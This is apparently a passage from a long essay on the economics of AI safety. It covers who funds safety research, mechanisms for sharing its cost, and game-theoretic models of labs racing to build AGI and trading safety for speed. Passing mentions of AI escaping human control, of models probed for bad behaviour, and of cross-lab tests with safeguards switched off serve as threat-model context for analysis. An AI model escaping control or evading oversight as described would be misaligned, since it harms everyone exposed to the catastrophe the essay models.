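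The donors are harder to explain, because Moskovitz and Tuna would get no more protection from a catastrophe than anyone else, yet their foundation accounts for more than half of the donations expected in 2026. People who care about strangers will pay for public goods that a selfish actor would not. In Olson's terms, Moskovitz and Tuna are the large member with the most at stake, and everyone else can leave the funding to them. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from new donors. This pattern is consistent with free riding, but also with most rich people not having thought about the problem.

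A sharper test is whether other donors give less when Coefficient Giving gives more, as they would under crowding out. In 2026, Longview and Macroscopic instead increased their giving even faster than Coefficient Giving did. This counts only somewhat against crowding out, because rapid progress in AI gave every donor a reason to give more at the same time, and nobody knows what Longview would have given if Coefficient Giving had not increased its giving.

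A rival explanation is that the money exists but too few people can spend it well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over several years, and that most of it is held up because very few advisers can vet projects. When the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter who had sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling and named five organisations that could each use another $10m right away. The foundation replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, its next project falls below the bar, or nobody has had time to reassess it.

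I find the shortage of grantmakers a convincing explanation for 2026, but a less convincing one for how the field got here. People need years to become good researchers or grantmakers, so the current shortage may partly result from too little money in 2018. The shortage also doesn't explain what developers do, since they already employ many of the world's best AI researchers and could move some to safety next week.

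Doubt about which research works also holds money back. In August 2023 four grantmakers on Manifund, a platform for small donations, gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* recounts that Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation that won $160m from Coefficient Giving. Large donors often wait for evidence that a group's work is promising, and the small donors who fund the early work bear the risk for all of them. Doubt is therefore compatible with the free-rider account, because it makes funding a project first riskier than funding it later.

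The funding pattern is also consistent with funders seeking private returns. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268m of venture capital in safety startups, from investors who expect a profit. That money will go to safety products somebody will buy, which leaves research that can't be sold short of funding, as free riding would.

All of this giving may soon depend more on the AI companies themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The industry's owners would then pay for some of the safety research that their companies leave undone, which would partly correct the externality. But the money would shrink if AI valuations fell, and a successful effort to slow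 the companies down might cause that.

### Ways to share the bill

The obvious remedy for free riding is a shared fund that everyone pays into. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10m for independent researchers. The fund shows that direct rivals can contribute to shared research, but it is so small relative to their budgets that it could hardly have replaced or added much to what the companies were already doing.

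The UK government's Alignment Project is larger. It began in July 2025 with over £15m from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs the project, OpenAI, Microsoft and others then added £12m, bringing the total to £27m. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI's share as £5.6m. The first round funded about 60 projects. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1m and come with access to computing.

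The fund's total grew by the full amount the newcomers contributed, so the earlier backers did not cut their contributions in response. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI took its £5.6m from its own safety budget. The whole fund is about what Anthropic spent on computing every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers have had their grants for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the results.

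Donors also pool money more loosely, by backing the same organisation. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised over $30m in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). With no agreed formula for who pays what, each donor can still hold back and hope the others make up the difference.

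Matching grants address free riding, since a donor who holds back a dollar also loses the matching dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6m that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, raised in its 2025 fundraiser. Nobody has measured whether the offer brought in new money. In a 2007 field experiment, the economists Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past donors to an American political charity and found that a matching offer raised donations per letter by 19%. Raising the match from one dollar to three for each dollar given made no further difference. If safety donors behave similarly, a match increases donations but comes nowhere near doubling them. Some of the increase may also be money that would otherwise have gone to other safety groups.

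Prizes move the risk of failure from the sponsor to the researchers. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for ideas on how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it has learned. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 of them, though none solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize of the same year offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges awarded eleven third prizes and no first or second prizes, so most of the money went unspent. Both contests probably added research, because many entrants were not paid for their work. But prizes only work for projects people can afford to do unpaid, which rules out most experiments on frontier models.

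Giving away tools seems to me the most promising of these methods, because a tool costs almost nothing to share once built. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, in 2024, and Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour, in 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining the inner workings of the company's open models, took about 15% as much computing to make as one of those models took to train. Few universities could have paid for that, so the release makes new research possible for them. When another developer uses a shared tool, it mostly replaces one that developer would have built, which is welcome here because it avoids duplicate work.

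OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a trade in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped with simulated misuse than Anthropic's own models did, while the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

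Neither company said what this cost, but it was probably cheap because both already had the tests and needed only staff time and access. The work was almost certainly additional, since no company would otherwise run its private tests on a rival's models and publish the results. Each also had a good reason to search thoroughly, because finding a flaw in a competitor's product wouldn't embarrass it. The exchange avoided free riding because each company got help in return for the help it gave. But it covered only two companies and models that were already on sale, and either company could have withdrawn at any time. The embedded evaluators that both companies agreed to in 2026 have continuing access, but they are outsiders who need to be paid.

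## Why do competing developers cut safety that all of them want?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

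Labs can underfund shared research even if they don't care who finishes first. A race gives them another reason to neglect safety, because precautions take time and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Several economic models describe how strong this pressure is and what it depends on.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

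A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. In equilibrium they choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. Now suppose one of them considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*.

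- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- Half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/2.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/2*e*. If this value is greater than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

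With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But then a team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win almost 60% of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.54. The other team would cut its safety too, and the cuts would continue until the AI was so dangerous that winning was hardly worth the extra risk.

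The danger disappears if *μ* rises to 2, because skill then decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners. It also disappears if enmity falls to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change *μ*, which depends mostly on the technology, but can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### More teams and more information

With *n* teams, each team wins only one race in *n*, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. The expected loss from a small cut in safety falls to *ε*/*n*, while the gain stays the same. The equilibrium safety level is therefore *μ*/*en*, which falls as the number of teams rises.

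Knowing more about the competition also raises the risk in most cases. The table gives the probability of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability compensates for weakness by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leading team can take only the precautions its lead allows, so it drops nearly all of them when a rival is close. With two teams, the race is safest when neither knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither can tell that it is weak or that the race is close. Knowing about a large lead doesn't offset these risks, since the leading team would have chosen complete safety anyway.

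More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The result about information depends on the details of the model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing over a dangerous military technology, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability. There is also some evidence from real people that weakness leads to risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified AI race were more inclined to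 choose the unsafe option.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a lab's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. Safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. In the model, when more labs share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

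The model also has a critical market size, above which labs race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Suppose a safe AGI would be worth 10 to the lab that built it, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each lab, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Reaching AGI then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. But a lab that stays out while a rival builds AGI has an expected value of −8, because a catastrophe would harm it too. Each lab therefore does better to race, although both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

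In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that labs might support industry-wide regulation for this reason. Common limits would free each lab from the pressure to keep pace. An executive who warns about AI while investing billions in it may therefore be sincere, though the model can't rule out other motives, such as wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

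Giving each lab more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical market size it also makes AGI safer, because labs spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few labs.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's earlier model of a single lab to several competing labs. It examines how much faster labs develop AI than they would under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor.

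The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future earnings.

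Delay lets safety research get further before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. Gan measures the net effect using hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. The "value of a month", *V*, is how much one more month of delay reduces *H*. If *V* is 1%, the delay lowers *H* by 0.01, which raises the labs' expected payoffs by about 1%.

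Labs hurry because they discount the future at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month and because they compete for a prize that goes to the commercial leader. In the main scenario, the prize is half of what the industry would be worth at the end of the race, a share Gan calls *π*. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^*κ*. If *κ* is 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

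Suppose one of *N* equal labs considers a month's delay.

1. Each lab produces one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the delay removes only *V*/*N*.
2. The lab loses *r* because its earnings come later, and a further *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because it is less likely to win the prize. With three labs, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff.
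3. The lab accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

For three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month. A common rule would delay all the labs together, removing the full amount of hazard without changing their odds of winning. The labs would then accept any month of delay worth at least *r*, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as it would under a common rule.

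Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%. Another 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, the risk that each lab imposes on the others but leaves out of its own calculation. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

### Racing compared with a common rule

The table gives the outcomes for three labs. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

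| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

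The common rule cuts capability research almost to nothing, yet the labs still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Each lab ends up with almost 3,000 times its initial computing power. A lab that slowed down by itself would reduce the risk much less than a common rule would.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or each lab's failure to count all the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If labs first count all the hazard they add, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then provides only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

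Developers cut safety because each counts only part of the risk it adds and because they are competing for a prize. These two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the risk it adds will accept three times as much risk for any given advantage, including a better chance at the prize. Removing either force therefore also removes much of the other's effect.

The race gets worse with more labs. Two labs would use 11% of their computing for capability research and run a 53% risk. Four would use 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. These figures assume that each lab's hazard shrinks as others join, so that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same. If each lab's hazard is fixed, each lab may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

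Labs also lose some of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Better research still helps, but about a quarter less than it would at the original speed.

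### Where the numbers come from

The inputs are judgments about a scenario, and Gan presents them that way. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. At that share, another month of delay would be worth 8.3%, and Gan set *κ* to make the contest just strong enough that the labs would refuse that month. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that fast, but it provides no evidence that they do.

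The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the labs' threshold falls to 1.7% a month and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest first then accounts for 69% of the improvement, and removing it second accounts for 20%, an average of 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, the hazard externality and discounting are enough to push labs past the assumed speed, and the contest explains nothing. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%. But those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and a researcher who gave 5% overall could give a much higher figure for that case.

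The calculation also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes three labs settle at 50%. The same total danger is spread over less time, so each month spent with a given model is riskier and hurrying reduces exposure more. If *κ* stays at 0.075, the labs race at the maximum speed.

All of this assumes that people learn how to make AI safer while they wait. If safety research made no progress, delay would only prolong the exposure, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Anyone who doubts that extra months would produce useful safety research should therefore doubt the case for a common rule. The model also leaves out what the labs earn from customers during the race and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for delay, while counting the benefits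 customers get from better AI would weaken it.

### The suicide region

In Gan's model, labs slow down at least somewhat when delay would remove enough danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

Two players can each pay a cost *I* to deploy an AGI worth *V*, which here stands for money and not for the value of a month. The AGI is safe with probability *p*, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

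- *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* for the player who deploys first
- −(1 − *p*)*D* for the player who waits while the other deploys

Deploying is better by *pV* − *I*. The catastrophe has disappeared from the comparison, because each player expects the same loss either way.

In the earlier example, AGI was worth 10, the chance of safety was 60% and each lab would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If deployment also costs 1, deploying first yields −3 and waiting yields −8. A lab will deploy first whenever *V* is above *I*/*p*, or about 1.7, although deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 15. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each lab would lose 200 instead of 20, the region would stretch from 1.7 to 135. Even with the original loss of 20, a planner who counted both labs' losses would require a *V* of at least 28.

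Nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive, whereas the prospect of a worse AI catastrophe makes the race more irrational without making it less attractive.

A player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 50%, deploying first is worth an extra 0.1 × *D*, where *D* is the size of the catastrophe. This "saviour premium" grows with *D*, so the players who most fear a catastrophe may race hardest. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

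The argument depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AGI. If the rival would wait too, both could spend the time on safety research, and waiting would lower the risk. Tan acknowledges that in another model, cooperation is stable if the players choose before the race begins and the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain, but assumes that the race is already under way. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even labs already in a race don't race without limit if they can see each other stop, because once the risk is high enough, each lab knows that if it stops, its rival will too. The suicide region therefore describes labs that can't observe or influence one another better than it describes rivals in general.

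A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe AGI would not cancel out. It would have to be twice *D* to make the players as cautious as the planner, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if *D* is the harm from global ruin. Smaller penalties would still narrow the region. Sharing the prize equally would eliminate the region, since neither player would gain by going first.

### When competition makes products safer

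Competition can also encourage safety. Drug companies are under great pressure to get to market quickly, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators can reject a poorly tested drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. In Tsoy's model, described earlier, companies overinvested in safety training even without a regulator, because it won them business from their competitors.

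Customers press developers only for the kinds of safety they can see, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that they may care more about features and performance. They also have little reason to choose a developer because it protects strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, concludes that market forces back up legal liability for small risks and for accidents that harm customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders.

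Liability can restore some of the incentive to invest in safety, but no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100bn runs a 1% risk of causing $1tn of damage. The expected damage is $10bn, but the company's expected loss is only $1bn, so it has too little reason to pay for precautions even if the courts work perfectly.

Liability can also change when competing companies deploy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can either deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. Deploying first wins a larger share of the market, but a company whose system proves unsafe must pay for part of the harm. When the risk of an unsafe system is fairly low, both companies may deploy too early. At higher risk, each would rather learn from the other's deployment, so they may deploy later than would maximize their joint profit. At still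 higher risk, neither deploys early, and competition no longer changes the outcome.

The high-risk case is more reassuring than Tan's model, largely because a company in that case can avoid liability by not deploying, whereas Tan's players suffer the catastrophe no matter who causes it. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has escaped human control.

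By one calculation, a company should pay for only part of the harm its product causes, because it receives only part of the benefit. Holding it liable for all the harm would make it too cautious. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a third of the harm. This gives a single company the right incentive, but competing companies may still deploy too early to win market share.

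Fear for its reputation gives a company the most reason to be careful when the public can tell which company was careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island might turn people against AI in general. If that happened, careful labs would lose customers too, and the industry's reputation would be a commons like Hardin's pasture.

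## Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma, or can restraint hold without enforcement?

Hassabis and Amodei's preference for a pause that every rival joins fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, the labs only need good reason to trust one another. Trust is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine or a believable threat of retaliation. Restraint can therefore hold without an outside enforcer if the race is a stag hunt, or if the labs can turn it into one themselves.

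### Five ways to make cooperation more likely

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They assume that a lab cooperates when it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how confident it is that its rival will cooperate. In the stag hunt from the first section, a lab needed to be 75% confident that its rival would cooperate. The table shows how that figure changes when each payoff changes by 1 unit.

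| Factor | What changes | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab is more confident that the other will cooperate | 75% |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | 60% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | 67% |
| Low advantage | Defecting while the other cooperates pays less | 60% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | 67% |

High trust does not change the 75% requirement, but it makes a lab more likely to meet it. The other four factors lower the requirement, and market forces, regulation and liability all work through those four.

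In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where the payoff was 2 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual cooperation, small changes to the payoffs may not be enough to secure cooperation. If a lab is fined 2 for defecting alone, the game becomes a stag hunt in which each lab needs to be at least 50% confident that the other will cooperate. If every lab that defects is fined, cooperating is better whatever the other lab does, so the labs no longer need to trust each other.

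Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. A regulator who doesn't know which game the labs are in could therefore assume it's a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs, though the labs might then face rules they didn't need.

Real cooperation is less clear-cut than these games suggest. Companies can invest more or less in safety, they may disagree about what they promised, and they can neglect safety without meaning to. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can build on the leader's research and wait to see what regulators and customers want. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to race.

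### When the danger outweighs the prize

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. They give a condition that separates the two games. In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for some parameter values.

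Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that develops it first and 40 to the other. If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, its chance is 80% and the other's is 20%. Accelerating therefore raises a country's chance by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 40), or 18. But if either country accelerates, the resulting AGI is more dangerous, which reduces each country's payoff by *c*.

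- If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 18 and loses 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *c* is 30, the same country gains 18 and loses 30, so it prefers to match its rival's restraint. This is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Here *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, and *x* is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating one.

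In Tan's model, even when *c* is 30, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it will bear the cost either way. It holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% (18/30) likely to hold back. This result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. If it added more than 18 to each country's cost, a country would hold back even if its rival accelerated.

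Countries can also respond to each other over time. Suppose *c* is 10, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round of development, and nothing the countries earn before then counts. If both stay careful, each can expect a payoff of 70. A country that accelerates can expect 78 if its rival never reacts. But if the rival notices and accelerates from the next round on, the first country keeps its advantage only if AGI arrives in the first round, and its expected payoff falls to 61.8. Accelerating is then worse than staying careful, although the same payoffs would make a single decision a prisoner's dilemma.

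The threat works only if the rival notices soon enough. In this example, cheating becomes worthwhile again if the rival takes eight rounds to respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. They also find that restraint is easier to sustain when careful development earns more before AGI. AI companies may find that condition hard to meet, since customers tend to want the most capable model available.

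### Two firms that can see each other

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier AI development, which raised the question of whether companies could do so without government help. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a follow-up to *Racing to Ruin*, examines this question using a model in which firms can change speed at any time.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each can see the other's progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the hazard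 continues until the threshold catches up, because their existing models are still dangerous.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, *λ*, everywhere above the safety threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 0.5, *α* is 40% a year and *β* is 20% a year. Two firms at the threshold could both race, or they could both pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

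- If both race, profits grow by 20% a year and the firms face the hazard *λ*.
- If both pace, profits grow by 10% a year and the firms face no hazard.

Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer pacing if the hazard is above 10% a year. The general condition is *λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). At a hazard of 15%, and with future profits discounted at 25% a year, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 5.

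But this equilibrium condition is incomplete, because one firm can't bring about joint pacing by itself. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth at the full rate *α* rather than *α* − *β*, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. Slowing down alone lowers its growth by 0.5 × 40%, or 20 percentage points. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 20% a year here.

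| Hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10–20% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 20% a year | Pacing |

Permanent pacing cannot be sustained at low hazards because either firm can get more by racing, however its rival responds. When hazards are high, a firm with a lead would not race permanently, since it would rather spend some time at the safety threshold, even if its rival uses that time to catch up.

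The middle region resembles a stag hunt, though Fudenberg and Koh don't use the term there. Both firms prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can sustain pacing with the threat that any departure will start a permanent race. The threat is believable because, once a race has started, each firm does best by racing. The firms don't need an outside enforcer, but each must expect the other to pace.

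When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms lose less growth by keeping to the threshold. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 4% and 8%. In Gan's model, however, labs responded to better safety research by going faster, which cancelled part of the benefit.

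### What the leader risks by slowing down

The model can also be used to calculate what the first firm to slow down could lose. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, and its rival would need half a year at full speed to reach that point. The hazard above the threshold is 15% a year. If the leader slows to the pace at which safety advances, both firms are safe immediately, because the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold. The rival catches up after a year and then either slows down too or keeps racing, in which case the leader starts racing again.

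| What happens | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| The leader never slows down | 5.0 |
| The leader slows down and its rival joins in | 6.1 |
| The leader slows down and its rival keeps racing | 4.8 |

A leader that slows down first loses about 4% of the firm's value if its rival doesn't join in, but gains more than 20% if the rival does. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to join in. This threshold is far lower than the 75% in the original stag hunt because the leader can change its mind when its rival catches up.

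The result is sensitive to the hazard. At 12% a year, the leader would hold back only if it were at least 68% confident that its rival would too. At 11%, it would keep racing even if it were certain of that, because it would lose too much by giving up its lead.

A leader with a longer lead also gives up more by slowing down. With a hazard of 15%, a leader one year ahead needs to be 39% confident, and one two years ahead won't slow down at all. Askell and colleagues expected a close race to make cooperation harder, because a firm gains more by cutting corners when a rival is near. But the leader in a close race also has less to give up. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the firms are racing for a single prize, as in most of the static models described earlier, or for profits that continue for years.

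Whether restraint holds also depends on when it starts. If the firms are level with each other but already above the threshold, they have to pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. In the example, this is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. If the wait is longer, both firms prefer to race, even though they would have preferred to pace if they had started earlier. An agreement that would work today could therefore fail in two years, even with the same firms and payoffs.

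### Hidden models

Companies can often see only the models that their rivals have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development can then race unnoticed during that time. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it never loses.

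Joint pacing can withstand more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the running example, with a hazard of 15% a year, pacing survives if models stay secret for no more than about four years. At 11%, the limit is eight months. Above 20%, pacing can survive however long models stay secret, since cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody notices. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the risk is only just high enough to make pacing attractive. In this version, racing also remains a possible equilibrium however long the secrecy lasts.

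Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give the nonprofit METR as an example and conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. But they assume that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. If a model could escape or cause harm during internal testing, secrecy would hide that danger as well as cheating.

The model leaves out other obstacles. Both firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the example, a firm that believed the hazard was only 5% a year would value racing at 10 years of current profit and pacing at 6.7, so it would race even if its rival were ready to pace. The model also has only two firms, so no third company can take advantage of their restraint. Safety improves at a fixed rate without anyone paying for it, so there is no free-rider problem in research. On the other hand, the firms care only about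 their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society.

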